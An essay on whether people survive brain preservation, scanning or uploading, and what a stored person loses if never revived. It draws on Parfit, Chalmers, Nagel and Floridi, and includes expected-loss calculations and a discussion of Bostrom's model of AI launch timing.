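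Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, replied that identity and what matters still diverge. Before the split, the shared stage is continuous with both later branches. But one of the two people who share it doesn't continue along the other's branch, so that person has what matters in somebody else's future. Lewis's view also has a strange consequence for archives, since the number of people sitting in a chair in 2026 would depend on how many copies someone made from the scan centuries later. Lewis answered that we ordinarily count people who share their present stage as one, but this way of counting is unintuitive at first.

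The philosopher Mark Johnston accepted that it might be reasonable to care about both halves of a divided person as if they were oneself, but he denied that this tells us much about ordinary life. He argued that division is a peculiar case in which our concern lacks its usual object. We can extend that concern to the nearest thing available and still hold that identity is what usually matters.

Johnston also attacked a more general argument of Parfit's. Parfit held that identity consists in nothing more than certain physical and psychological facts, so only those facts can matter. Johnston pointed out that everything we value ultimately consists in facts about particles, and that no fact about particles matters by itself. If the argument worked, it would show that nothing matters. He thought instead that the lower-level facts matter because of what they add up to.

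If Johnston is right, we can't apply Parfit's conclusion about branching to a case where a body dies and one emulation starts. Nobody has divided in that case, so it again matters whether the emulation is the same person.

### People as animals

On biological views, the emulation isn't the same person. Eric Olson, their best-known defender, argues that each of us is a human animal. His strongest argument is that there is certainly an animal sitting in your chair, with a working brain, and it would be odd to say that it doesn't think. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you couldn't tell which one you were. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. The view also makes it easy to say that you were once a foetus, even though a foetus has no memories or plans to connect it psychologically to you now.

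An animal continues to exist for as long as its life processes do. A scan of an animal is not an animal, and an emulation is at best a very good model of one. So w is 0 for the emulation, even if it is conscious and has all of the original's memories.

Repairing a preserved body is a harder case for this view. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three routes to revival: repair in place, scanning followed by restoration, and scanning followed by emulation. Someone who holds a biological view could accept repair in place if the revived organism is the same one that was frozen. Human embryos can spend years in liquid nitrogen and then grow into children, and most people would say the embryo continued to exist in the freezer. A body whose proteins have been locked together by aldehydes is further from working order than a frozen embryo, and at some point repairing a body becomes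 building a new animal out of old parts.

Many people reject Olson's view because of a thought experiment about brain transplants. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain responsible for thought and memory, into another body, most people would say that you went with it. Olson has to say that you stayed behind without a cerebrum.

### What you would be afraid of

In a 1970 paper, the British philosopher Bernard Williams asked the reader to imagine being told, "You will be tortured tomorrow." You are frightened. Your captor then adds that you will lose all your memories before the torture, which sounds like a second misfortune. Next you learn that you will wake with false memories, and then that these will match the memories of another living person. Finally, you learn that this person will be given your memories. None of these additions seems to give you a good reason to stop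 being afraid, and the last concerns only what happens to somebody else.

Yet the same events, described from outside, look like two people swapping bodies. People who hear that version first tend to think that the torture victim is the person whose memories are in the tortured body. Williams didn't claim to have settled the matter, but he thought relying on the body-swap description was risky.

Williams's case also applies to archives. If you were about to lose your memory and then be tortured, knowing that a perfect scan of you was safely stored probably wouldn't comfort you much. This suggests that we expect our future experiences to happen where our bodies are. Parfit replied that Williams's story proceeds by small changes, which can keep us afraid even after fear stops making sense. He may be right, but his reply seems less persuasive when you imagine that you are the one about to be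 tortured.

Hayworth imagines a researcher who is about to copy a man called John and asks him which of the two Johns should get a pinprick afterwards. John says it makes no difference. After the copying, the researcher picks one John, who is frightened, while the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this to show that people are illogical about the self, because the two Johns are still almost exactly alike.

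But the two answers are consistent under Parfit's theory. Before the copying, John stands in the same relation to both later men. Afterwards, each has begun a separate life, and the one who feels the pin will remember dreading it, while the other will remember being let off. So the John chosen for the pin has good reason to be frightened, even if people are patterns.

### A program is not a person

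In Nautilus' *Could an AI Be Immortal?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the pattern view because it puts people in the wrong category. A program is abstract, like an equation. It can be written down in many places, but the program itself isn't located anywhere and doesn't cause anything. People have locations, notice time passing and make things happen, so they aren't programs.

Philosophers call a general kind of thing a type and each particular instance of it a token. In Schneider's example, "the Tesla Model 3" can mean a design or the particular car in your driveway. If someone crushes your car, the design and other cars of that model still exist, but your car is gone. She applies this distinction to Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who uploads himself to a ship's computer just before aliens take him apart. The computer then runs another token of the same type, and Data himself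 has been destroyed. She allows that he could last for a very long time if he replaced his parts as they wore out.

Schneider's case involves an android, but the reasoning also applies to a human scan. It refutes the claim that the stored file is the person. But a pattern theorist can agree that a person is a concrete process and still claim that a later process continues the earlier one if it has the right memories from the right source. Calling the two processes separate tokens then assumes that this claim is false. The car example doesn't help much here, because nobody thinks a car's survival depends on memory.

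### Chalmers's kinds of uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, brings most of these arguments together and classifies the ways someone might move a mind into a computer. Uploading can be gradual (the brain is replaced part by part), instant, or delayed (the scan is kept for later). It can destroy the original brain or leave it intact. It can also be reconstructive, meaning someone rebuilds the mind from whatever evidence about it is left. In these terms, the emulation outcome is instant destructive uploading on a very large scale, and the delayed revival outcome may involve delayed uploading.

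For w to be above 0, an emulation first has to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that a good enough one would be. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive exactly the same signals, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish all at once when one tiny part was swapped, which seems very unlikely, or fade while the person kept sincerely insisting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the person stays conscious throughout. The argument assumes that chips could copy a neuron's behaviour perfectly. People who think that consciousness requires biology may also be more willing than Chalmers to accept that it would fade.

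A conscious emulation of a person could still be somebody else. A perfect twin of Chalmers would have the same conscious states as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival wouldn't save him. Chalmers sets out one argument that a person would survive uploading and one that they wouldn't.

One argument against survival supposes that somebody uploads Dave and leaves his body unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, with Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. DigiDave would be just the same if the process had destroyed Dave's body, so it seems that he would still be a copy and Dave would be dead.

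One reply is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body, which many people find hard to accept. Chalmers thinks the optimist would do better to treat the case as branching, as Parfit would, and say that Dave survives as both.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with equivalent circuits. It is hard to believe that any single month's operation kills him, and after 100 months he is fully uploaded. Now suppose the whole process takes a day, then an hour, then a second. If Dave survives the slow version, it is hard to say why he wouldn't survive the fast one, and the limit of this series is instant uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best answer is that survival depends on the intermediate stages. A ship whose planks are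 replaced over many years is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading, the one kind that is impossible when only an archive is left, because it has to start with a living brain.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Reconstructive uploading is the most ambitious kind of uploading Chalmers discusses. A superintelligent AI might, for example, collect Einstein's writings, recordings and genetic material, along with other people's memories of him, and infer a mind that fits all of this evidence. Chalmers includes brain scans among the possible evidence, and with detailed scans the case is close to ordinary delayed uploading. He thinks much the same options about survival plausibly apply to reconstruction from other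 sources.

Records alone seem much worse than a scan, even to someone who thinks continuity can have any cause. Many different minds could have produced the same letters and videos, so the AI would have to invent most of the memories. An invented memory isn't a memory of anything, since nothing that happened to Einstein caused it. Even if the AI correctly guessed that he once dropped a cup on a particular stair, the match would be luck.

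If an AI builds a memory from a letter describing an event, a chain of causes connects that memory to the event, so a reconstruction could have some real links to the original person. But Parfit's rough threshold for strong connection was at least half the number of direct links that hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. A reconstruction from a lifetime's messages would presumably fall far short of that, because people never mention much of what they carry over from day to day.

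### What philosophers answer

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about two of these cases. Of those who answered the question about a teletransporter that uses new matter, 35.2% accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.1% towards death. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, the figures were 27.5% for survival and 54.2% for death. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question has no definite answer.

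The two sets of answers were strongly correlated, at 0.65. The extra pessimism about uploading probably comes partly from doubts about machine consciousness, since a teletransporter produces another biological brain. In the same survey, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it.

About 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. The uploading question was optional for most of them, but those who had to answer it gave much the same answers as those who chose to.

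Philosophers' theories of identity predict their answers about the teletransporter quite well. Chalmers reports from the 2009 survey that those with a psychological view more often thought the person survives than dies, by 67% to 22%, while those with a biological view more often thought the person dies, by 70% to 12%. So did those who hold that identity is a further fact, beyond anything physical or psychological, such as the presence of a soul, by 47% to 33%. In 2020, 43.7% of those who answered favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological one and 14.9% a further-fact view.

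### Putting numbers on w

*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) begins with a choice that can be used to measure w. You are dying after a car crash. The doctors can scan your brain and run the upload in a new body, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of your actual brain. Suppose the upload is certain to work and you would be sure to survive a successful transplant. If you would take the transplant only when its chance of success was above 30%, you are treating the upload as worth 30% of ordinary survival, so your w is 0.3. The test doesn't work for Olson, who wouldn't regard either operation as a reliable way to save you.

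The main views imply roughly the following values, assuming that the scan is complete and the emulation conscious:

| View | Scan run as an emulation | Preserved brain repaired in place | Mind rebuilt from records alone | Person grown from a genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with any cause | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Above 0, but probably low | 0 |
| Psychological continuity with the normal cause only | 0 | Close to 1 if the original structures are still there | 0 | 0 |
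| Biological views | 0 | 1 if it is still the same organism, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schneider's view, extended to people | 0 | 1 if it is still the same concrete thing, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further-fact views | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but most would say 0 |

The genome column is the least controversial, since a genome preserves neither the old organism nor any of its memories. The table has no rows for Lewis and Johnston because they argue about whether identity matters, and each would still need a theory of what identity consists in. If the scan is incomplete, the value in the first row falls by an amount that depends on what is missing.

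Someone who isn't sure which view is right can average across them, weighted by how likely each seems. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives a 50% chance to psychological continuity with any cause, 20% to the version that needs the normal cause and 30% to a biological view. Their average w for an emulation is 0.5, because only the first view accepts it. For a preserved brain repaired without much replacement, the average is close to 1, because all three views accept the result. If they give a mind rebuilt from records a w of 0.1 on the first view and 0 on the others, its average is 0.05.

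An average of 0.5 reached in this way describes a person who thinks that either they or a stranger will wake up, and that the two are equally likely. This is different from Parfit's idea of surviving to a degree.

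## What does a stored person lose if nobody revives them?

If nobody ever revives a stored person, the survival weight w makes no difference, because there is no later life that might or might not be theirs. Suppose that Marta, a healthy woman of 45, goes into flawless storage in 2030, when she would otherwise have had 40 more good years, and nobody ever revives her. Her friend Ines, who had just as much to look forward to, dies painlessly on the same day and is cremated. The main accounts of why death is bad give very little support to the idea that Marta was luckier than Ines, though many people would feel that she was.

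### Epicurus and the missing experiences

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) held that death is nothing to us. He left only a compressed version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), revised in July 2026, fills in roughly like this:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
2. Being dead isn't an experience.
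3. Anything that isn't an experience is good or bad for a person only if it causes her to have good or bad ones.
4. Being dead doesn't cause her to have any.
5. So being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

Dying is another matter, since it can hurt.

This argument applies whether or not the body is preserved. Marta has no experiences in storage and Ines has none after cremation, so an Epicurean has no reason to pity either of them, or to congratulate Marta. Storage could still be a reasonable choice for an Epicurean. If someone revives Marta, storage will have led to pleasures, so step 3 allows it to be good for her. If nobody does, she has lost nothing.

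Marta's body still exists, and some defenders of biological views think that an animal continues to exist as a corpse while its parts stay in much the same order. On that view, according to the encyclopedia entry, "we could survive indefinitely, by arranging to have our corpses preserved." But hardly anyone wants to survive in that sense. As Nagel (1970) remarks in *Death*, a corpse can suffer only the sort of mishap that might happen to a piece of furniture.

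The American philosopher Thomas Nagel disputes the first step of the argument. He imagines a man who never finds out that his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. An Epicurean has to say that nothing bad has happened to this man. Nagel thinks it more natural to say that the betrayal is bad for him even if he never learns of it, which would also explain why discovering a betrayal hurts.

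Step 3 also has a problem. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, and the same drug would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a joyous occasion. An Epicurean could reply that both sleepers wake up and go on with lives that contain less pain or less joy, whereas Marta doesn't wake up. But her life also contains less joy than it would have, because it is 40 years shorter.

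### The years that don't happen

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. On this view, how bad it is depends on how much less welfare her whole life contained than it would have if she hadn't died then. The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five of suffering, so her death is bad for her on balance. If the 25 years she missed would have been wretched, the same death might have been good for her.

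Marta and Ines each have 45 years of welfare and then none. Each would otherwise have had 40 more good years, so each loses 40. On the deprivation account, then, **a person stored for ever loses as much as a person destroyed**. This is true whether or not storage counts as death, because the account only compares the life each woman had with the life she would otherwise have had. If nobody uses the stored information, Marta gets no more life, even if Merkle is right that a person isn't dead while the information survives.

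Marta's loss depends on how long she would have lived otherwise. A patient with two weeks to live loses two weeks by going into storage, while Marta loses decades from the same procedure.

One objection is that people miss out on many goods without being harmed. Most of us would have better lives if we were geniuses, but not being one isn't usually a misfortune. Or suppose a stranger decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You are millions poorer than you would have been, but it sounds odd to say that the stroke harmed you. The philosopher Kai Draper suggests that missing a good is harmless when the good was very unlikely. Nagel also asks how possible a good must be before missing it is a misfortune.

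Draper's suggestion doesn't affect Marta's main loss, since anyone would have expected her to live 40 more years. It bears more on the second life she might have had after revival. If the chance of revival was one in a billion, missing it is much like missing the lottery ticket. But if somebody wiped the archive the night before technicians were due to start reviving her, that looks like a serious loss, separate from the one she suffered in 2030.

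The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, pointed out that nobody minds the time before their birth, although they didn't exist then any more than they will after death. Nagel answers that Marta's death takes away time in which she would have been alive, whereas she couldn't have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Frozen embryos weaken this reply. A child from an embryo that spent 20 years in a freezer could have been born 20 years sooner, but few people would say the child had lost 20 years. Parfit's explanation is that we care more about good things in our future than in our past. That seems to fit the embryo case better, although it explains the attitude more than it justifies it.

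Nagel's reply also implies that there is no loss unless somebody suffers it. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him, but it wasn't a misfortune for the children he never had. So if nobody ever grows a new person from a stored genome, no such person has missed out.

### When does the loss happen?

While Marta is alive and well, she hasn't lost anything yet, and afterwards nobody is suffering. Epicureans conclude that there is no loss.

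The philosophers Neil Feit and Ben Bradley say that death makes a person worse off during the years she would otherwise have enjoyed, which for Marta are 2030 to 2070. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no level of welfare at all, not even zero. Storage might make Feit and Bradley's view easier to defend, since a patient under anaesthetic plausibly has a level of zero, and a body that somebody could restart is a little like that patient. But even if Marta's level is zero and Ines has none, neither of them benefits from those years.

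Julian Lamont instead dates the loss to the event that guarantees it. For Ines that is a single event. Marta would have two such events. She loses her ordinary 40 years when she enters storage, and any chance of a second life when the archive fails, perhaps because a cooling system breaks down in 2700. This view seems to get ordinary cases wrong. If you catch flu on Monday and feel ill on Wednesday, you are worse off on Wednesday, not Monday.

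Nagel thinks the misfortune of death has no definite location in time. Bach had more life than Schubert, he writes, but Shakespeare hasn't so far had more death than Proust, though he died earlier. By the same reasoning, James Bedford, in storage since 1967, hasn't built up a larger misfortune than someone stored last week.

Fred Feldman answers that the loss doesn't need a date, because it is a comparison between the total welfare in two possible lives. If one life contains less welfare than the other, that is a timeless fact, like the fact that 6 is less than 7. This seems to be the least troublesome answer. An Epicurean can still insist that every real harm happens at some time, but that claim needs an argument, and the case of the betrayed man suggests that it may not be true.

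### What she wanted, and who would have had it

On a different account, death is bad because it thwarts desires. Marta wanted to finish a book and see her daughter grow up, and now she won't. Her desires can be thwarted without her knowing it, just as, in the encyclopedia entry's example, a parent's wish for a child to be happy can come true far away without the parent ever hearing about it.

The desire account is slightly more favorable to storage, since an archive alone could satisfy a wish to be remembered. But most of what people want requires them to be there. Storage can even leave someone with more thwarted desires. If Marta was stored hoping to wake up, she has one more than Ines, who never thought about it.

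Successful revival wouldn't restore everything either. A woman revived after 400 years could finish her book, but she would have missed her daughter's childhood unless her daughter was stored too. In the delayed revival outcome, everyone is stored, so the two might carry on from where they stopped.

George Pitcher argued that a desire that is eventually thwarted makes a person worse off while she still has it. If so, somebody who wipes an archive in 2430 affects how well Marta's life was going in 2030, which sounds like backward causation. Pitcher denied that it is. He argued that, similarly, if the world ended under the next American president, that would make it true now that the current president is the second-to-last. Newborns are a harder case for his account, because they have hardly any desires about the future yet seem to lose a great deal by dying.

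The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thought the deprivation account has the opposite problem. It implies that a newborn who would have lived to 80 loses more than a 20-year-old with the same life expectancy, whereas most people think the 20-year-old's death is worse. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he proposed discounting the lost years according to how closely the individual at death is tied to the later self who would have enjoyed them. He called the result a time-relative interest. If a newborn's ties to later life have an average strength of 0.1 and a 20-year-old's have 0.9 (both invented figures), the newborn's discounted loss is 80 × 0.1 = 8 years and the 20-year-old's is 60 × 0.9 = 54 years.

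McMahan describes a young person with a fatal disease whose only cure destroys all memory and transforms the personality. Patients who take it go on to live long and happy lives, but many people would hesitate. McMahan's account explains their hesitation, since someone only loosely connected to the patient would live those years. Reviving a stored person's body with few of their memories would be similar.

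Time in storage doesn't affect these ties, because memories don't fade in a perfectly preserved brain. If someone repairs the brain after 400 years, the woman who wakes could be as closely tied to the woman who was stored as you are to yourself yesterday. It is harder to make this case for an emulation, because McMahan thought that our concern for our own future depends largely on the same brain continuing to work.

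Critics reply that injuring a baby would then be a minor matter, because babies have only weak ties to their future selves. McMahan answers that if the baby lives, the injury damages the strong interests of the adult it becomes. This implies, awkwardly for an archive, that slightly damaging a stored baby whom someone will revive could be worse than destroying it. But on his account, as on the deprivation account, people whom nobody ever revives lose as much by being stored as by being destroyed. The accounts differ only on how large that loss is.

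### Sleep, coma and suspended animation

People go without experiences every night and don't mind. Nagel uses this to show that people who object to death don't usually object to unconsciousness, as long as it doesn't take much time from their waking life. He also thinks almost everyone wouldn't care whether they died now or fell into a coma now and died 20 years later without waking up.

Long-term freezing is the next step. If freezing didn't shorten anyone's conscious life, Nagel writes, it would be inappropriate to pity people who were "temporarily out of circulation". Three hundred years in a freezer might feel from the inside like an abrupt change of scene. For someone with 40 good years ahead, the cases compare like this:

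| What happens | Good years lost |
|---|---|
| A night of dreamless sleep | None |
| A ten-year coma, then full recovery | About 10, because the body keeps ageing |
| A coma that lasts until death | 40 |
| 300 years in storage, then 40 good years after revival, with w = 1 | None |
| Storage without revival | 40 |
| Cremation | 40 |

Sleep and suspended animation are harmless because the person wakes up afterward. If nobody revives Marta, her storage is like a permanent coma, and it makes no difference that her brain is in much better condition than a coma patient's.

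It is less clear whether she is dead in the meantime. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry said that someone who was frozen and later revived would be in suspended animation, not dead. The current version defines dying as losing the capacity for the activities by which an organism maintains itself. A frozen embryo still has that capacity, because warming it is enough to restart those activities. A machine that took a person apart into atoms and later put the atoms back together would be restoring a life that had ended, if it brought back the same person. A brain preserved with aldehydes is probably closer to the disassembled person than to the frozen embryo. None of this changes the last column of the table.

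### Working out the expected loss

When someone goes into storage, nobody knows whether a revival will follow. The loss to expect is

expected loss = value of the life forgone − w × q × value of the revived life

where q is the chance of revival. Suppose that Marta forgoes 40 good years and would have another 40 after revival. For q, take 0.25, a generous figure close to the physicians' median answer.

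| q | w | Expected loss in good years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 40 − 2.4 = 37.6 |
| 0 | Any value | 40 |

The 30-year loss is an average. With w at 1, three people in four would lose 40 years and the fourth would lose nothing. If everyone alive were in one archive, probably either all of them or none of them would be revived, because a single decision or power failure could affect them all. The average loss would be the same, but there would be a one-in-four chance that everyone comes back.

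The revived life might also be a bad one. If whoever ran the archive treated emulations so badly that their lives were worth −40, Marta's expected loss at q = 0.25 and w = 1 would rise to 50, and cremation would have been the better choice. For the patient with a fortnight left, if the revived life is worth +40, the expected loss is 0.04 − 10, a gain of almost ten years. The same values of q and w can make storage a good choice for a dying patient and a disaster for a healthy population.

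### How long to wait for a cure

These numbers can affect AI policy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares ageing to a condition that is fatal if untreated, and building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for it. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when

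(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success meant living for 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the rest of the paper adds complications, such as the chance to make the technology safer by waiting.

The model gives people who die without superintelligence no further chance. Now suppose that all of them go into storage, with q at 0.25 and w at 1, and that revived people also get 1,400 years. The following calculation isn't Bostrom's, but it only adds one term to his. Without a launch, people can expect 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years, so launching is better only when

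(1 − x) × 1,400 > 390, so x < 72%.

In general, the threshold is about 97% minus w × q, which is about 85% if w is 0.5. If w is 0, it stays at 97%, because the 1,400 years would go to a stranger and give nobody now alive a reason to wait. Two people who agree about the engineering and the danger could therefore still disagree about whether preservation is a reason to hold off, because one of them thinks a revived copy would be somebody else.

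The calculation assumes that a failed launch would end the stored people's chances too. It also counts every year of life equally, but Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. Roughly adjusting for this, using the paper's middle setting for how quickly extra years lose value, lowers the two thresholds from 97% and 72% to about 93% and 69%.

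Even with lives this long, Marta would do better to live out her 40 years before going into storage. That gives her an expected 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years, while going in now gives her 350, so storing her early leaves her 40 years worse off, as before. The expected-loss formula gives 40 − 0.25 × 1,400 = −310, which looks like a gain, because it leaves out the chance of revival she would still have if she waited.

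The weakest assumption behind the 72% is that somebody learns to revive and rejuvenate people without superintelligence. Bostrom's timing model allows a version that doesn't need it. There, everyone can expect

40 × (1 − s) + 1,400 × s × (1 − p) years,

where s is the share of today's people still alive at launch and p is the risk of catastrophe at that point. Waiting lowers both. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. Now let everyone who dies during the wait go into storage, and let a successful superintelligence revive a quarter of them. The second s becomes s + 0.25 × (1 − s), and the best delay rises to a little over three years. If the risk starts at 50%, it goes from about nine years to about twelve and a half. Preservation buys some patience on these figures, though nothing like a century of it.

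Bostrom makes a similar point about medicine, though he doesn't model preservation. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and lose less than they would now by waiting ten.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, who worked on the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians, argued directly for preservation in an August 2026 essay, "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction". According to the Cryonics Society's summary, the essay argues that society would feel less pressure to rush dangerous AI for the sake of cures if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine. The Society is sympathetic to the idea but calls the essay "speculative commentary, not a research result". The calculations above support the direction of this effect, at least for people who give w a fairly high value. They can't show that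 the pressure to hurry comes mainly from the fear of death, since companies and governments have other reasons to race.

Other critics think the comparison leaves out too much. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people want things a count of life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. This objection fits the desire account, on which a failed early launch thwarts far more than the wish to go on living. Another commenter reran the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the delay they would accept rose from 8 months to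 11 years, a much bigger change than preservation makes.

A commenter in the same discussion agrees that advancing cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best delay for people now alive, but points out that hardly anyone signs up, even though the technology may have been good enough for decades. The 72% threshold assumes that everyone who dies goes into storage. If only half of them did, the threshold would be about 85%, and at today's uptake it would be 97%.

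## Is the information worth keeping if nobody is ever revived?

In the storage-only outcome, Marta's genome, letters and brain scan stay in a vault permanently, along with everyone else's. She has lost as much as Ines, who left only ashes. Even so, most people would hesitate to erase the records. Some of that hesitation is easy to explain, because it comes from concern for people who might still use them.

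### What readers could get from it

A survivor could reread a husband's letters. Historians could gain more, because most of the surviving evidence about the past comes from people rich or powerful enough to leave some. *Data, Death, and What Comes Next*, a University of Maryland College of Information review of a book by the Swedish researcher Carl Öhman, reports his view that digital data could give a more diverse and representative picture. If a later species found the vault, the most useful thing in it might be an account of how we died out.

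This value depends on how likely it is that someone will read the archive, and it doesn't require keeping everyone's information. A historian of diet could probably manage with a sample of 100,000 people, and the eight-billionth brain scan would add very little. So usefulness can't explain why anyone would want to keep Marta's file in particular. To see whether the archive has any other value, we will assume from here on that nobody of any kind ever opens the vault.

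### Floridi's case for respecting everything

The broadest argument that an unread archive still matters comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Information Ethics*, a paper he first presented in 1998. He wanted a foundation for computer ethics, and he proposed that everything that exists has some moral worth as an information object.

An information object is a bundle of data about what a thing is, together with rules for how it behaves. Floridi's example is a chess pawn. Its colour, its position and the moves it can make are what make it a pawn, so if the piece goes missing, a cork can replace it. People, spiders, databases and stones can all be described this way, though Floridi doesn't think people are only information objects.

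Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, reaches this position by starting from Kant, who held that only free and rational beings have worth in themselves. Floridi imagines Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never do anything freely. Most people think it would still be wrong to take her organs at will, so her worth must depend on something less demanding than reason, perhaps on being alive. But Mary's corpse seems to deserve some respect too. In the *Iliad*, Achilles drags Hector's body behind his chariot for days, and Apollo protests that he is dishonoring "senseless clay". Floridi sees no good reason to stop extending moral worth before it covers everything.

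He derives four principles about "entropy", by which he means the destruction, corruption or depletion of information objects, not the entropy of physics. The principles are that we should not cause entropy, should prevent it, should remove it, and should extend and enrich the world's information.

Wiping the vault would break the first principle. Floridi imagines two worlds that are identical except that one has lost a unique database. He thinks the world that still has it is better, "perhaps very slightly", even if the database made no difference to anyone. He also says it would be silly to treat deleting an old copy as a crime, so the objection applies mainly to deleting the last copy.

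But an unopened vault does badly by some of Floridi's own standards. He lists availability, accessibility and fertility among the properties that make information flourish, and counts their opposites as forms of entropy. Making the archive could also be wrong in itself. "We are our information," Floridi writes, and he thinks a husband who secretly reads his wife's diary wrongs her even if he finds only happy memories of their marriage. By that standard, anyone who copied the whole world's private messages without asking would have wronged billions of people before the vault was closed.

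### Brey's vat of toxic waste

The philosopher Philip Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect but denies that they must therefore be valuable in themselves. We take care of a stranger's keepsake because it matters to the stranger, and a flag because of what it stands for. Even if ancient monuments and great rocks were valuable in themselves, they might be so for different reasons, and a speck of dust might have no such value.

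Brey's best-known objection is that Floridi's theory gives everything equal worth. If things have worth simply because they are information objects, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. By the same reasoning, Marta would have the same worth as her file.

In *Information Ethics*, a later paper answering his critics, Floridi (2008) argues that everything can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical objects take up space but differ in size. He adds that destroying things can even be a duty, as culling sometimes is for environmentalists. His first paper had already ranked responsible agents above everything else, on the grounds that only they can understand the world's information and deliberately improve it.

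This is a good answer to the objection that Floridi's theory values everything equally. But the ranking depends on people's abilities, which they have whether or not anyone describes them as information objects. The distinctive part of his theory explains only why the lowest-ranked things have some value.

It is harder to say why they should be above zero at all. Floridi argues that we should presume a thing has worth until someone shows otherwise, because there is little to fear from respecting the universe too much. That isn't quite true while people are alive, because cooling and guarding a vault takes money and electricity they could use. The presumption does the least harm when everyone has gone, but by then there may be nobody left to follow it.

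Brey also doubts that information exists without someone to receive it. You can tell from its rings that a tree is fifty years old, but only if you have the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year. Floridi replies that describing things as information doesn't make them subjective, just as describing water as H₂O doesn't make its chemistry subjective. He seems to be right about the pattern on a disc, which exists whether or not anyone looks at it. It is less clear whether the pattern still means anything about Marta when no possible reader is left.

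Brey would base respect for objects on their value to people, or perhaps to animals. If there were no people or animals, now or in the future, the archive could matter only because people who are now dead once cared about it.

### Can anyone still wrong the dead?

In 1984, George Pitcher wrote that the dead are "so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*), and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong dust. Pitcher's solution, as Hauskeller (2017) explains it, is that the victim is the person who was once alive. If you promise Marta that you will look after her letters, then burn them after she dies, you have wronged the woman you made the promise to. Pitcher thought she could also be harmed in this way.

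The American philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested that some interests survive a person's death, much as an estate's debts and claims do. In an early essay he allowed that this might be "a kind of fiction", though one that living people have good reason to maintain. According to *Can dead persons be harmed?*, he dropped that qualification in a later paper, where he held that events after death can thwart a person's interest in a public cause, in the welfare of others or in their own good name. Feinberg also distinguished defeating an interest, which a flood can do, from invading one, which only a human being can do. In the usual legal sense, only an invasion counts as harm. If the vault's roof falls in after the last person has died, the collapse is not a harm in this sense, because no one is left to invade an interest.

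Ernest Partridge replied that an interest has to belong to somebody. *The interests of the dead* sets out his view that a duty to the dead would mean owing something to a person who does not exist. This is a serious problem for the idea that interests can exist without their owners. It is less of a problem for Pitcher, because Marta did exist and wanted things while she was alive.

Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* raises another objection. If later events can thwart the interests of people who have already died, earlier events should be able to thwart the interests of people who don't exist yet. A king who wrecks an economy in 1900 would then have thwarted the interests of a Mrs White whose laundromat fails in 2020. A defender of Pitcher can probably accept this. The king acted in 1900, but Mrs White was worse off when she owned the laundromat, just as Pitcher thinks Marta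 is worse off while she still cares about her letters.

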